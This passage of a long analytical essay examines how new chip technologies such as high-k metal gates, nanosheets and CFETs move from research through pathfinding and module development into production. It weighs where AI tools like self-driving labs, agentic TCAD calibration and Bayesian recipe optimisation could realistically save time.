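All six innovations in the table succeeded, so the table can't show how likely a new idea is to reach production. Many competing ideas didn't. In the late 1990s, several groups worked on biaxial strain, which stretches silicon in two directions at once, but Intel found its own method more effective and easier to manufacture. IBM dropped the plastic insulator and tried several other ways of depositing copper before it settled on plating. Hu proposed two transistors to DARPA, but the leading chipmakers adopted only the FinFET. The table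 also leaves out ideas that are still in the laboratory after decades, so the average of its intervals would underestimate how long even the ideas that eventually succeed take.

### High-k metal gate: seven years of material problems

A transistor's gate switches it on and off with an electric field that crosses a thin insulator to reach the channel. Chipmakers thinned this insulator with each node to give the gate better control. At Intel's 90-nanometre node in 2003, it was a layer of silicon dioxide 1.2 nanometres thick, or about five atoms. Electrons were passing through it by quantum tunnelling, and this leakage had grown about a hundredfold in two years.

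The way out was an insulator with a higher dielectric constant, k, which measures how strongly a material concentrates an electric field. The gate's control over the channel depends on its capacitance:

capacitance per unit area = ε₀ × k ÷ thickness

Here ε₀ is a physical constant, and k is about 3.9 for silicon dioxide. In Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (2008), a researcher estimated that the new hafnium-based insulators had a k six to eight times that of silicon dioxide. If k is six times as high, a layer 7.2 nanometres thick gives the same capacitance as 1.2 nanometres of silicon dioxide, and far fewer electrons tunnel through the thicker layer.

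Intel began its search around 1996. To get answers quickly, the researchers built simple capacitors instead of transistors, then charged and discharged them repeatedly. They tried oxides of aluminium, titanium, tantalum, hafnium, zirconium and lanthanum, among other materials. For the first two years all of them worked poorly, because charge got stuck at the edge of the insulator and changed the capacitor's behaviour from one cycle to the next.

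Both of the researchers' deposition methods had caused the problem by leaving gaps and pockets where charge could collect. The researchers switched to atomic layer deposition, in which a gas coats the wafer with one layer of atoms and stops reacting once it has covered the surface. A second gas then reacts with that layer and adds the next. Hafnium and zirconium insulators grown this way were much more stable.

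When Intel built transistors with these insulators, they needed too much voltage to switch on, and charge moved through them slowly. In simulations, the charge slowed because vibrations in the insulator scattered passing electrons. The simulations also indicated that a gate with far more free electrons would screen out these vibrations, which meant replacing the silicon gate with a metal one. Experiments confirmed the screening effect, and the metal gate also solved the voltage problem.

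Intel then had to find two metals, because chips contain two types of transistor, n-type and p-type, and each needs a gate with different electrical properties. In the usual order of steps, the metals also had to withstand the heating that repairs the silicon after doping, which implants impurities to set its conductivity. Many attempts failed. Intel eventually added the metal after the heating, an order known as gate-last, which many competitors considered too difficult. Other companies tried turning the silicon gate into a nickel compound, but nearly all had given up on that by late 2006.

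In mid-2003, Intel built the first transistors that met all the requirements, using its older 130-nanometre technology. It had not yet combined both types on one wafer. In late 2004, it decided to use the new transistors in its 45-nanometre node. It made a working memory chip with more than a billion transistors in January 2006 and launched processors in November 2007. Research had taken about seven of the eleven years.

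AI that proposes new materials would have helped mostly with the easier part of this work. According to Semiconductor Digest, a trade publication, identifying the dielectric was relatively simple, but building it into manufacturable transistors was much harder. During Intel's two bad years, searching through candidates faster would have helped little, because the deposition methods were spoiling all of them. Faster simulation would have been more useful, since simulation pointed the researchers to the metal gate.

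A faster search could also have brought the product forward, because Intel already needed a new type of insulator. The company had been unable to thin its existing one since 2003, and leakage was heating laptops and draining their batteries. The need was not absolute, though. According to Real World Tech's *Process Technology at IEDM 2008*, most manufacturers kept the old type thick enough to limit leakage at 45 nanometres and expected to change at 32.

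### The nanosheet: new steps and a long wait

Engineers make the stacked silicon sheets of a nanosheet transistor by growing alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium and later removing the silicon-germanium. They need the silicon-germanium because each silicon sheet has to grow on a solid surface.

Engineers cut the layered stack into narrow strips and build a dummy gate across them as a placeholder. They then etch away some of the silicon-germanium from the sides, leaving small cavities between the ends of the silicon sheets, and fill these cavities with an insulator called the inner spacer. Next, they grow the transistor's source and drain against the ends of the sheets. Current flows between these two terminals. The engineers then remove the dummy gate and etch away the rest of the silicon-germanium, which leaves the silicon sheets suspended. This step is called the channel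 release. Finally, they coat each sheet with a high-k insulator and fill the remaining gaps with gate metal.

Nanosheet transistors need an inner spacer, which FinFETs do not. The spacer separates the gate from the source and drain, reducing unwanted capacitance that slows the transistor. imec calls it the most complex module of the nanosheet flow. According to Semiconductor Engineering, the etch that makes the cavities for the spacer has to remove silicon-germanium while barely touching silicon, and stop at the same depth in every cavity, because the depth sets the gate length. A thicker spacer lowers the capacitance but raises the transistor's resistance. A writer for Semiconductor Digest estimated from a cross-section that IBM chose a thickness of about 5 nanometres for its "2 nm" transistor.

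The papers that Mukesh and Zhang cite give a rough history of this work. Samsung published a transistor with several stacked channels in 2004, and Jones (2018), in *IEDM 2017*, credits the French institute Leti with the first stacked nanowires, a closely related structure, in 2006. In 2015, an IBM team made nanowire transistors with as few changes as possible to the FinFET process. IBM's stacked nanosheets followed in 2017. In 2019, IBM teams were still publishing basic parts of the process, including a new etch for the silicon-germanium and an insulating layer beneath the stack.

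Samsung therefore spent only part of the 18 years between its first device and its first product making nanosheets manufacturable. No node needed them until FinFETs reached their practical limit, which Semiconductor Engineering puts at a fin width of 5 nanometres, corresponding to the 3-nanometre node. Intel's fins were 8 nanometres wide at its 22-nanometre node and still 7 nanometres wide at the 10-nanometre node it announced in 2017, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. If concentrated work began with the 2015 paper, it took about seven years. The other eleven were mostly exploration, with no product depending on the result. This split is approximate because companies don't publish how many people worked on a project.

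Other technologies that nanosheets rely on also matured during the wait. The nanosheet process uses a high-k insulator and adds the gate metal last, two techniques that Intel first brought into volume production in 2007. A chipmaker that wanted to produce nanosheets in 2004 would have had to develop those techniques as well.

Faster research therefore brings a node forward only if pathfinding doesn't already have a good enough transistor to choose from. It would probably have brought high-k forward but, at least until the mid-2010s, would have done little for the first nanosheet product. Development could still slip. Jones reported that Samsung planned nanosheets for a 4-nanometre node in 2020, but they arrived in 2022 at 3 nanometres.

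### CFET, the option still in research

The main candidate to follow the nanosheet is the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET. Today's chips place n-type and p-type transistors side by side, while a CFET stacks one on top of the other to save area. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites research from the Chinese Academy of Sciences in which CFETs shrank memory cells by more than 40%.

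One review cites an industry forecast that CFETs will replace nanosheets in 2034, at a node called A7. The date is uncertain, because the review also places CFETs at the 1-nanometre node, which would come earlier. In December 2024, TSMC engineers reported a working CFET inverter, the simplest logic circuit, which needs only one n-type and one p-type transistor. A billion-transistor memory chip is much harder to make because a single rare fault can spoil it. If CFETs take as long to get from test chips to a product as nanosheets did, chipmakers will need convincing test chips by about 2029 to meet the 2034 date.

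CFET researchers have to build the upper transistor without damaging the lower one, then connect both. AI could help them simulate heat and stress in the stack, but they will still have to test wafers to find out whether a process step damages structures made earlier.

### What a self-driving laboratory can do

In a self-driving laboratory, a program chooses an experiment, machines carry it out and measure the result, and the program uses the result to choose the next one. Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues built such a system at the Japanese telecoms company NTT to grow films of gallium oxide, a promising semiconductor for power electronics (*Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, 2026). The system grew the films by sputtering, which knocks atoms off a block of material so that they settle on the wafer.

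The program could adjust temperature, power, argon flow and oxygen flow. It used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks settings that look either good or informative. The goal was to lower the film's Urbach energy, an optical measure of disorder in the material. The first seven runs varied only the temperature, and the program chose the settings for the other 59. The best result was 182 millielectronvolts (meV) in run 56, and a repeat gave 184. The previous best for a sputtered film was 280, although other ways of growing the material had reached 150.

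Sixty-six runs is a small number for four settings. Testing every combination of ten values per setting would take 10,000, though a competent engineer wouldn't search that way. The researchers then trained a second model on the data to learn how each setting affected the film. Most of the effects simply added up, except that the best oxygen flow depended on the temperature. People then tuned the settings one at a time, followed by temperature and oxygen together, and reached 163 meV. This shows that understanding why a recipe works can help more than a few extra runs, much as Intel's engineers gained from asking why their transistors carried too much current. It doesn't show that people search better than the program, because they had the program's data to learn from.

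A good film is still far from a production step. NTT's wafers were 2 inches across, with about one thirty-fifth the area of a 300-millimetre wafer. Someone loaded up to five at a time by hand and carried each finished film to the optical instrument, although the researchers expect robots to take over this work. The film's surface roughness was about 1.2 nanometres, which is fine for a 55-nanometre film but as much as the full thickness of Intel's gate insulator in 2003.

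To use a film like this in a logic process, engineers would have to make transistors with it, produce the same film across a full-size wafer, and show that it survives all the later steps. Its optical quality is weak evidence that it would meet most of these requirements. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that, for the resists used in lithography, improving materials, process settings or software alone will no longer be enough, because the causes of defects interact.

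Self-driving laboratories are therefore most useful where the experiment is short and one measurement is a good guide to what the engineers want. Intel's capacitor tests were short, but for two years their results were misleading about the materials. A program trained on those results could have rejected hafnium along with every other material.

### Programmes that promise a shorter path

Equipment makers and governments have tried to shorten the time it takes new technology to reach the fab by funding research together or sharing expensive machines. Applied Materials, a large American equipment maker, announced its EPIC research centre in California in 2023 and said the centre would cut several years from the time between concept and commercial use.

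DARPA's 1997 contract with Berkeley led to a published FinFET in two years, but another 13 years passed before customers could buy one. Also in 1997, two industry consortia set up a high-k research centre. Physics Today reported that researchers from 14 universities evaluated hundreds of combinations of insulators and gates there, and the centre's director said it played a pivotal role in identifying hafnium oxides. But Intel, IBM and Bell Labs had already begun their own research in secret, so it is hard to tell how much time the centre saved.

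Applied Materials' promise is more believable where researchers lack a suitable machine. Intel used atomic layer deposition to overcome its first high-k problem. IBM needed plating machines that could process large numbers of 200-millimetre wafers before it could make copper chips in volume. If researchers can use production-type machines years before a fab buys them, they may find such problems much earlier.

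A shared centre can help less with the work that follows the first large test circuit, because that work depends on a chipmaker's own complete process. Intel's high-k memory chip worked in January 2006, but the company needed another 22 months to bring performance, reliability and yield to the level required for selling processors.

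## Pathfinding: choosing the transistor, materials and dimensions

Research produces more options than a chipmaker can afford to develop. TechInsights' *Cost, Cycle Time, and Carbon-Aware TCAD Development of New Technologies* (2025) puts the research and development cost of a leading-edge node at about $10 billion. Pathfinding engineers narrow the options, mostly by simulating devices, drawing trial circuits and debating the results. They process few wafers at this stage.

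### What has to be fixed

Designers assemble most of a logic chip from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as inverters. The cells sit in rows of equal height, and their width is a multiple of the gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next. Cell height and gate pitch therefore largely determine how much logic fits on a chip.

Foundries keep most of these dimensions secret. *PROBE3.0* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes a 3-nanometre node invented for academic use, based on public roadmaps and papers. The table combines that node's dimensions with the plans reported in *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

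| Choice | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor type | Shape of the channel and gate | Second-generation nanosheet (TSMC A14) |
| Gate pitch | Width of the cells | 45 nm (Choi and colleagues) |
| Metal pitch | Spacing of the wires in each layer | 24 nm in the finest layers, 720 nm in the coarsest (Choi and colleagues) |
| Cell height | Height of the rows | 100, 120 or 144 nm (Choi and colleagues) |
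| Wiring scheme | Number of metal layers, and the side that power comes from | Power from the front (A14) or from the back (A12) |
| Patterning method | Type of scanner and exposures per layer | Existing EUV scanners (A14) |
| Targets | Speed, power, area and cost | 10–15% faster than N2, or 25–30% less power, with 23% more logic per area (A14) |

These choices constrain one another. Engineers often give cell height in tracks, the number of parallel wires that fit within it. Schuddinck, Bufler and colleagues compared several transistors in five-track and four-track cells in *PPAC of sheet-based CFET configurations for 4 track design*. At their wire pitch of 16 nanometres, a four-track cell is only 64 nanometres tall. Nanosheets were unsuitable at that height, and so were forksheets, a variant with an insulating wall that lets neighbouring transistors sit closer together. The stacked transistors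 of a CFET fit. A team that sets a density target requiring four-track cells has therefore more or less committed to a CFET, even if no one can manufacture one yet.

Companies can also choose differently from the same options. In 2022, Tom's Hardware expected TSMC's 1.4-nanometre node to benefit from High-NA EUV scanners, which print finer lines than existing EUV machines. TSMC has since decided to do without them through 2029, and one of its executives called them very expensive. Intel plans to use them for its competing 14A node. It's too early to know which company has chosen better.

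Cost can settle the choice between designs that are close in speed and power use. TechInsights describes how Tokyo Electron, an equipment maker, used simulation to compare two ways of building a CFET. The monolithic method makes both transistors in one stack, while the sequential method adds a second layer of silicon for the upper one. The sequential version was 3% slower, used 6% more power and cost 15.3% more. According to TechInsights, the cost difference changed the decision. TechInsights sells the cost model, so it has an interest in making this claim.

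### Building the node on a computer

Guichard, Weinbub and colleagues (2025) describe the usual chain of simulations in *Driving Four Decades of TCAD Innovation*. They work for Silvaco, which sells software for technology computer-aided design (TCAD), the simulation of manufacturing steps and transistors.

The engineer first enters a sequence of steps, such as an etch or an implant, into a process simulator, which calculates the shape and composition of the resulting transistor. A device simulator then calculates how much current flows through the transistor at each voltage. The engineer uses the resulting current-voltage curves to derive a compact model, a simplified set of equations fast enough for simulating whole circuits.

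The first circuit is often a ring oscillator, a loop of inverters that keeps switching, so its frequency shows how fast the transistors are. In the Silvaco example, a higher implant dose shortened the delay but raised the power. The engineers could thus see, without processing a wafer, how one machine setting would affect a circuit.

Next, the team draws a library of trial cells. Choi and colleagues generated 41 cells for each version of their node and used commercial design software to arrange them into larger trial circuits. This step can change how the options rank, because a transistor that looks excellent on its own may need so many contacts that the wires no longer fit above it.

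Simulations are poor at predicting whether an untried etch will stop at the right depth or a new film will stick, so for the riskiest steps the team runs short loops and makes a few simple test structures on silicon. Managers then choose among the options by comparing them against the targets.

### Choosing the cell and the process together

Chipmakers used to define the process first, and designers then had to work within it. In design-technology co-optimisation (DTCO), process engineers and designers develop the process and the cells together. *Exploiting Challenges of Sub-20 nm CMOS for Affordable Technology Scaling* (2015) describes how this works. Process engineers tell the designers which patterns they can print. The designers try to draw a few basic cells with those patterns, then report which features helped and what else they need. Both groups revise their proposals and try again.

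The power rail, a wide wire that supplies each row of cells, is one example. In one of Choi and colleagues' libraries, cells with four tracks for signals are six tracks tall because the rails take up the rest. Burying the rails below the transistors makes the chip harder to manufacture, but the cells shrink to five tracks, still with four for signals, which saves 17% of the area. When the rest of the power wiring also moves to the back of the wafer, the trial circuits shrink by up to 24% and use up to 8% less power.

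These results come from an invented node. TSMC's A16 offers a rough comparison, because Tom's Hardware describes it as essentially N2P with backside power. TSMC expects A16 to be 7–10% denser than N2P on a chip that is half logic. If the memory and analogue circuits don't shrink, the logic must shrink by about 13–18%. The processes differ too much for this to refute the 24% figure, but a best case in a trial circuit may well overstate what customers get.

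A change of layout can also simplify the process. eeNews Europe's *imec shows double row cfet standard cell for a7 process node* describes a cell in which two rows of CFETs share one wall of vertical wiring. A process team working alone would have had no reason to propose this layout, but sharing the wall reduces the cell height from 4 to 3.5 tracks and makes memory cells 15% smaller. It also removes the need for an additional deep connection between the upper and lower transistors, which would have been difficult to etch.

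DTCO can bring modest gains even without a new transistor. TSMC expects it to let N2U, a later version of N2P, run 3–4% faster than N2P or use 8–10% less power.

### Where simulation still depends on wafers

A simulator needs values for many physical quantities that nobody can calculate accurately from first principles, so engineers calibrate it by adjusting those values until its results match measurements of real devices. ITRS's *Modeling and Simulation* (2013) listed experimental validation as a main difficulty across most areas of simulation. Many effects act at once, and without experiments carefully chosen to separate them, engineers get a model that reproduces old data but can't predict new results. For etching, *A Novel Approach for Semiconductor Etching Process with Inductive Biases* (2021) adds that engineers have to calibrate the simulator separately for each machine, because no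 two machines behave exactly alike.

*Agentic TCAD Calibration Workflow for Oxide Semiconductor Transistors* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Georgia Tech, Samsung and NVIDIA used a language-model agent to calibrate a simulation of a transistor they had made with an indium-tungsten oxide channel. Several physical models could reproduce the transistor's measured curves. The agent compared the simulation with the measurements, looked in the simulator's manual and the research literature for an explanation of any mismatch, and proposed one change at a time. A person approved each change, and the team kept it only if it reduced the overall error. After five changes, the error had fallen by a factor of 14.

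The team had calibrated the model on two curves from a transistor with a channel 1 micrometre long. It then simulated three other voltages and a channel twice as long, without adjusting the model again. The threshold voltage, at which the transistor switches on, was off by at most 46 millivolts, and the maximum current by at most about 15%. That may be accurate enough for engineers to make a first comparison of channel lengths with fewer wafers.

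When the tungsten content rose from 2% to 4%, the team recalibrated the model on measurements of the new material. They had to lower one parameter, the effective density of charge-donating impurities, by a factor of 40. The fitted work function of the gate also changed, though it normally depends on the gate metal, which suggests that the model was partly compensating for something else. Jeong and colleagues warn against reading the fitted values as direct measurements of the material. The model could therefore replace wafers with a different channel length, but not a different composition.

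The gap may be wider at the leading edge. Their channel was about 80 times as long as the gates in IBM's "2 nm" transistors, where quantum effects and small errors in shape matter more. Semiconductor Engineering's *Process Model Precision* describes how engineers calibrated a simulated fin to wafer measurements ten times, each from a random starting point. The largest error in each of the four results it reports was between 0.7 and 2.5 nanometres. An error of 2.5 nanometres in the width of a 6-nanometre fin would be about 40%.

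### The data that AI lacks

Researchers often train AI on simulated transistors because measurements of real ones are scarce. Wong (2026), in *AI and TCAD for Inverse Design and Defect Discovery*, explains that chipmakers keep their data confidential and that defective devices are hard to collect in large numbers, because production volumes are small while a process is immature and yields are high once it has matured. The most useful data would be three-dimensional maps of a transistor's interior, matched with its electrical behaviour, but these are almost impossible to obtain.

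Wong's own early results show why simulated data are a risky substitute. His team trained a model to work out a diode's properties from its electrical curves. It did this very well on simulated curves that weren't in its training data, but on measured curves it gave absurd answers, including layers metres thick and more dopant atoms than the material has atoms. Real measurements contain noise and defects that the simulation had left out, and the model treated their effects as changes in the few quantities it covered. Adding noise to the training data and compressing the curves to their main features made the answers plausible.

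The number of choices is another problem. Wong estimates that a model needs about three values of each parameter to learn a trend, so n parameters require 3ⁿ simulations. That means 2,187 simulations for seven parameters, the most his group had tried with these methods, and about 387 million for 18. Better sampling reduces these numbers, but a whole node has far more than 18 parameters. By comparison, the self-driving laboratory at NTT had to choose only four settings.

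Models also do poorly outside the range of their training data. In one test that Wong cites, a model could cover a parameter space about four times as large as the one it was trained on. With three parameters, that would be only about 1.6 times the range of each. This is a serious limit for pathfinding because the most important options are often ones nobody has built.

### Faster evaluation and better judgement

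Analysis and decisions probably take up a larger share of pathfinding than of any later stage. Choi and colleagues write that feedback from trial designs to the process engineers takes weeks to months, and that preparing new design kits for another round can take just as long. None of this time is spent in the fab, and automation can remove much of it. For example, the flow in *DTCO acceleration to fight scaling stagnation* generates cells automatically, which avoids building a full design kit for every option.

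Suppose a team runs five DTCO rounds of eight weeks each, with six weeks for preparing and analysing trial designs and two for reaching a decision, and needs another 12 weeks for test wafers. If AI makes the six weeks of work ten times faster, each round takes 2.6 weeks. The five rounds then take 13 weeks instead of 40, and the total falls from 52 weeks to 25. The team might well use the saved time to study more options, however. Finishing early would help only if the module engineers were free to start, and they may still be busy with the previous node.

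Several studies support the assumption that AI can evaluate known options faster. Wong's group trained a model to calibrate a simulator for gallium oxide diodes, and it did about as well as Wong had after tens of hours of work. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* (2024) reports cells up to 19.4% smaller than those from an existing automated method on an industrial 2-nanometre node. But published speed-ups can be misleading. Wong criticises studies that claim to cut days of simulation to less than a second without counting the simulations needed to train the model.

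There is much less evidence that AI improves judgement about untested options. *AgenticTCAD* (2025) used language-model agents to optimise a nanosheet transistor, but the target was defined in simulation. If the simulator is wrong about a new material, the search will give a wrong answer however fast it runs. Better evidence would be a prediction that experiments later confirm, as happened with Intel's metal gate.

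Better judgement would be more valuable than speed in pathfinding. A fault in the choice may appear only when all the modules are combined on complete wafers, perhaps two years later, as Intel found at 10 nanometres. By then the company has bought machines and customers have begun designing for the node. If a wrong choice delays the node by 18 months, an extra month of pathfinding saves time on average when it lowers the probability of that mistake by more than about 6 percentage points. A wrong choice can also affect later nodes, since chipmakers expect to use a new transistor for several generations. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* describes this as an industry concern about CFETs.

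A chipmaker could test an AI system on the company's past decisions by giving the system only the data available at the time. But a company makes such a choice only once every two or three years, and it rarely finds out how the options it rejected would have turned out.

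## Module development: finding a recipe for each step

Once pathfinding has fixed a node's dimensions, the module teams have to produce them on a wafer. Every step in a module needs a recipe, the list of machine settings for processing the wafer. Many of the hardest recipes are for plasma steps, in which an electrically charged gas etches material away or deposits it. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), a team at Lam Research, an American maker of plasma machines, tested whether AI could find such a recipe more cheaply than an experienced engineer.

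### What an etch recipe has to achieve

The Lam team chose an etch that makes a hole about 200 nanometres wide and 2,500 deep in silicon dioxide. Its recipe has 11 settings: the pressure, two radio-frequency powers, the flows of five gases, two settings for pulsing the power, and the wafer temperature. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) gives ranges taken from the Lam study, including 5 to 120 millitorr for the pressure and −15 to 80°C for the temperature. It also lists the six targets that a recipe has to meet at the same time.

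| Measurement | Target | Problem if the recipe misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 2,250–2,750 nm | Hole ends too early or too late |
| Etch rate | Over 100 nm per minute | Step takes too long |
| Mask left over | Over 350 nm of the original 750 | Mask may wear through |
| Width at the top | 190–210 nm | Opening has the wrong size |
| Top width minus bottom width | −15 to 15 nm | Hole tapers or flares |
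| Greatest width | 190–210 nm | Sides bow outwards |

Ions from the plasma strike the bottom of the hole and help reactive fragments of the gases remove the oxide. The carbon-rich gases also leave a Teflon-like film that protects the mask and the sides of the hole. Too much film stops the etch, while too little can let the sides bow or the mask wear away. Adding oxygen thins the film, which can correct one measurement but spoil another. Even with only ten values per setting, there would be 100 billion possible recipes, of which engineers typically test about a hundred.

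Engineers have to test each recipe on a wafer because nobody can calculate the result accurately enough. The shape of a feature's sides isn't visible from above, so each test also needs a cross-section, which destroys the sample. Old recipes are useful only as a starting point. In Silicon Semiconductor's *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development* (2023), Keren Kanarik said that a recipe from three years ago would probably not give exactly the same result today, because hidden variables change.

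### Short loops and split lots

An etch team can usually work with short loops, since it can judge a hole without building any transistors. To learn more from each loop, engineers split the lot, giving different wafers different settings. To compare four new recipes with the current one, for example, a team can etch five of the lot's 25 wafers with each. All the wafers have the same film and pattern from the same run, so a clear difference in the holes probably comes from the etch. The five repeats show how much the result varies when the recipe stays the same. The team could instead test 25 recipes on one wafer each, but then it couldn't tell whether a good result came from the recipe or from an unusual wafer.

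Engineers also split full-flow lots when they need to know how a recipe affects a working transistor. Splitting is easy on single-wafer machines, but a batch furnace requires a separate run for each setting.

Engineers can split a lot to test several recipes on different wafers in roughly the time it takes to test one. An AI system that reduces the number of trials therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the number of days.

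### Lam's competition

Kanarik and colleagues ran the competition on an extended version of SEMulator3D, Lam's software for simulating chip manufacturing, because real wafers would have been too expensive and differences between them would have made the results harder to compare. A player submitted a batch of one or more recipes, received the six measurements and a picture of each hole, and then chose the next batch. Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and measurements, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the machine. The player who met all six targets at the lowest total cost won.

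Guessing was impractical because only about one in 35,000 random recipes met the targets. The human players included six process engineers with doctorates, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. Three people with no relevant experience also played for comparison.

The engineers submitted four recipes per batch on average and nearly always changed only one or two settings at a time. They improved quickly at first, then slowed near the target, where they struggled to get all six measurements right at once. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones to make the same progress. But Kanarik told Silicon Semiconductor that experience made no difference in the final fine-tuning, when all the players seemed to be "shooting in the dark".

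The best engineer spent $105,000. That matches 84 recipes in 21 batches of four.

### How Bayesian optimisation chooses the next trial

The computer players were three versions of Bayesian optimisation, the method that NTT's self-driving laboratory used to grow films. The program uses a statistical model to predict the result of each untested recipe and estimate the uncertainty of that prediction. The model is often a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results, so the uncertainty is small near recipes the team has tried and large far from them.

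The program then needs a rule for choosing a recipe. Lam's most successful algorithm picked the one with the lowest score:

score = predicted distance from the target − κ × uncertainty

Here κ sets how strongly the program favours uncertain recipes. Suppose recipe A has a predicted distance of 10 and an uncertainty of 2, while recipe B has a predicted distance of 14 and an uncertainty of 8. With κ = 1, A scores 8 and B scores 6, so the program tries B, which has the worse predicted distance but could turn out much better. If B's measured distance is 16, the uncertainty around B shrinks and the program will probably try A next. With κ = 0.5, A would have scored 9 and B 10, so the program would have started with A.

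Lam's other two algorithms picked the recipe with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far. All three chose one recipe at a time, but Bayesian optimisation can also choose a batch of recipes at once. Leeftink, Doll and colleagues did this in *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025). They drew several plausible versions of the model at random and took the best recipe under each.

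### Algorithms alone, and after a human start

Lam's algorithms started with no information about etching. Each tried 32 random recipes spread over the full range of settings and then selected further recipes itself. The team ran each algorithm 100 times and stopped any run whose cost reached $105,000 without meeting the target.

Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the expert. The team let one run continue past the limit, and it met the target at $739,000. If the 32 starting recipes counted as one batch, they cost $33,000, and a run that reached the limit chose only about 36 more recipes itself, which is very few for a process with 11 settings.

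The team next had the expert start and an algorithm finish. It gave the algorithm the expert's data up to one of five handover points, A to E, and a narrower range of settings that the expert considered promising. With the earliest handover, A, no algorithm beat the expert in more than 43% of its runs. All three algorithms did best at C, where the best of them had a median cost of $52,000, just under half of what the expert spent alone. Handovers after C raised the total cost because the expert's extra trials cost money without helping the algorithm much.

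The team estimated that random guessing within the narrower range would have beaten the expert 13% of the time, while the best algorithm beat the expert only 11% of the time when it searched the full range. A large part of the expert's contribution was therefore to rule out hopeless settings. The algorithm then did better than the expert near the target, where it could adjust all the settings at once.

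These results come from a single simulated step, and the simulator matched real etching data only qualitatively. It calculated the hole on a 25-nanometre grid, which is coarser than the 24-nanometre spacing of the finest wires in the academic 3-nanometre node. The winning recipe also didn't have to work with any other module. The best handover point depended on the engineer and the algorithm, and was clear only afterwards. However, Kanarik said a wide range of handover points still saved money.

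### From fewer trials to fewer days

Kanarik told Silicon Semiconductor that halving the cost might also roughly halve the time. That depends on how the trials are run. Lam's players paid for every recipe, but recipes in the same batch run at the same time, so calendar time depends mainly on the number of batches.

The table below starts from the expert's 84 recipes. It assumes each round takes 14 days, the length of the illustrative short loop described earlier, whether the round tests one recipe or four. The last column instead uses 6.8 days, the length of that loop if AI makes analysis and decisions ten times faster.

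| How the trials run | Recipes | Rounds | Days at 14 per round | Days at 6.8 per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recipe per round | 84 | 84 | 1,176 | 571 |
| Half as many recipes, one per round | 42 | 42 | 588 | 286 |
| Four recipes per round | 84 | 21 | 294 | 143 |
| Half as many recipes, four per round | 42 | 11 | 154 | 75 |
| Half as many recipes, two per round | 42 | 21 | 294 | 143 |
| Engineer runs 6 rounds of four, then algorithm runs 11 single recipes | 35 | 17 | 238 | 116 |

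Halving the number of recipes halves the time if the team runs them one by one, and nearly halves it if the team keeps running them in batches of four. If the team cuts the batch size to two instead, it uses fewer wafers but takes just as long.

The last row shows one way to reach Lam's $52,000, with $30,000 spent before the handover and $22,000 after it. This halves the expert's cost but cuts the time by only 19%, because the algorithm runs one recipe per round. If the handover came after $20,000, a search with the same total cost would take 20 rounds, one fewer than the expert's 21. An algorithm that proposed four recipes at a time could fit its 11 recipes into three rounds and cut the whole search to 126 days. It would probably need more than 11, though, because it would choose all four before seeing any of their results.

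In this example, faster analysis and decisions save more time than handing over to the algorithm does. They cut the search from 294 days to 143 without reducing the engineer's 21 rounds. An optimisation program could provide some of that speed, since it picks the next recipe within minutes, but engineers have to be willing to run it. Kanarik and colleagues warn that the algorithms changed many settings at once without explanation and often tried recipes that looked like steps backwards, so engineers may be tempted to intervene.

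Module teams work in parallel, and the first complete wafers cannot run until the slowest team finishes. Saving even a lot of time on one recipe therefore brings the node forward only if that module is on the critical path.

### Giving the program a better start

Lam's algorithms did badly on their own because they started with no prior knowledge, which researchers have since tried to supply. Gu and colleagues, one of whom works at Lam, trained a neural network to imitate the etching machine. They trained a second network to find a recipe for the desired hole, first using the imitation and then the machine itself. After five rounds with the machine, the recipe met all six targets. The paper compares this with 84 trials for a senior engineer and at least 20 for Lam's combined method.

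That comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because the five rounds don't count the data needed to train the first network, and Lam's algorithms had no such data. The "machine" was also a simulation, because real trials would have cost too much, so the result is promising but not yet evidence of how the method would perform in a fab. The final hole was less than 6 nanometres deeper than the minimum, so a real etch 0.3% shallower would have failed.

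Another approach is to predict the shape of the hole before anyone etches it. In *EPreNet*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) simulated a silicon dioxide etch under 918 sets of conditions and trained a network on pictures of how the shape developed in each one. The network needs 39 milliseconds per picture, while the simulator takes about 1,300 seconds for a complete etch. But in its most accurate form, the network predicts the second half of an etch from ten pictures of the first half, so the simulator still has to run the first half. When the network got only the first picture, its average error in the angle of the sides rose from 1.4 to 3.0 degrees.

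The errors were larger on microscope images of real etches. In the two sets of conditions Lu and colleagues tested, the angle was off by about 6 and 9 degrees. In a hole as deep as Lam's, an error of 6 degrees would move each side by about 260 nanometres at the bottom, more than the width of the hole. The network might help engineers discard poor settings, but they would still have to run test etches with the good ones.

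In *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data*, Jia, Shah and colleagues (2026) used measurements of real wafers from the start. They studied a process that cuts deep trenches in silicon, for tiny mechanical sensors and for wiring that passes through a chip. For each of two recipes, their program adjusted eight parameters of a free simulator until the simulated trenches matched real cross-sections, then predicted eight further trenches. With about ten measured trenches, the adjustment reduced the average error in depth from more than 80% to 2.5% for one recipe and 0.8% for the other.

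The angles of the trench walls are a weaker test, because all the real angles were within about 2 degrees of vertical. The predictions were off by about 0.8 degrees on average, but guessing 90 degrees every time would also have been close.

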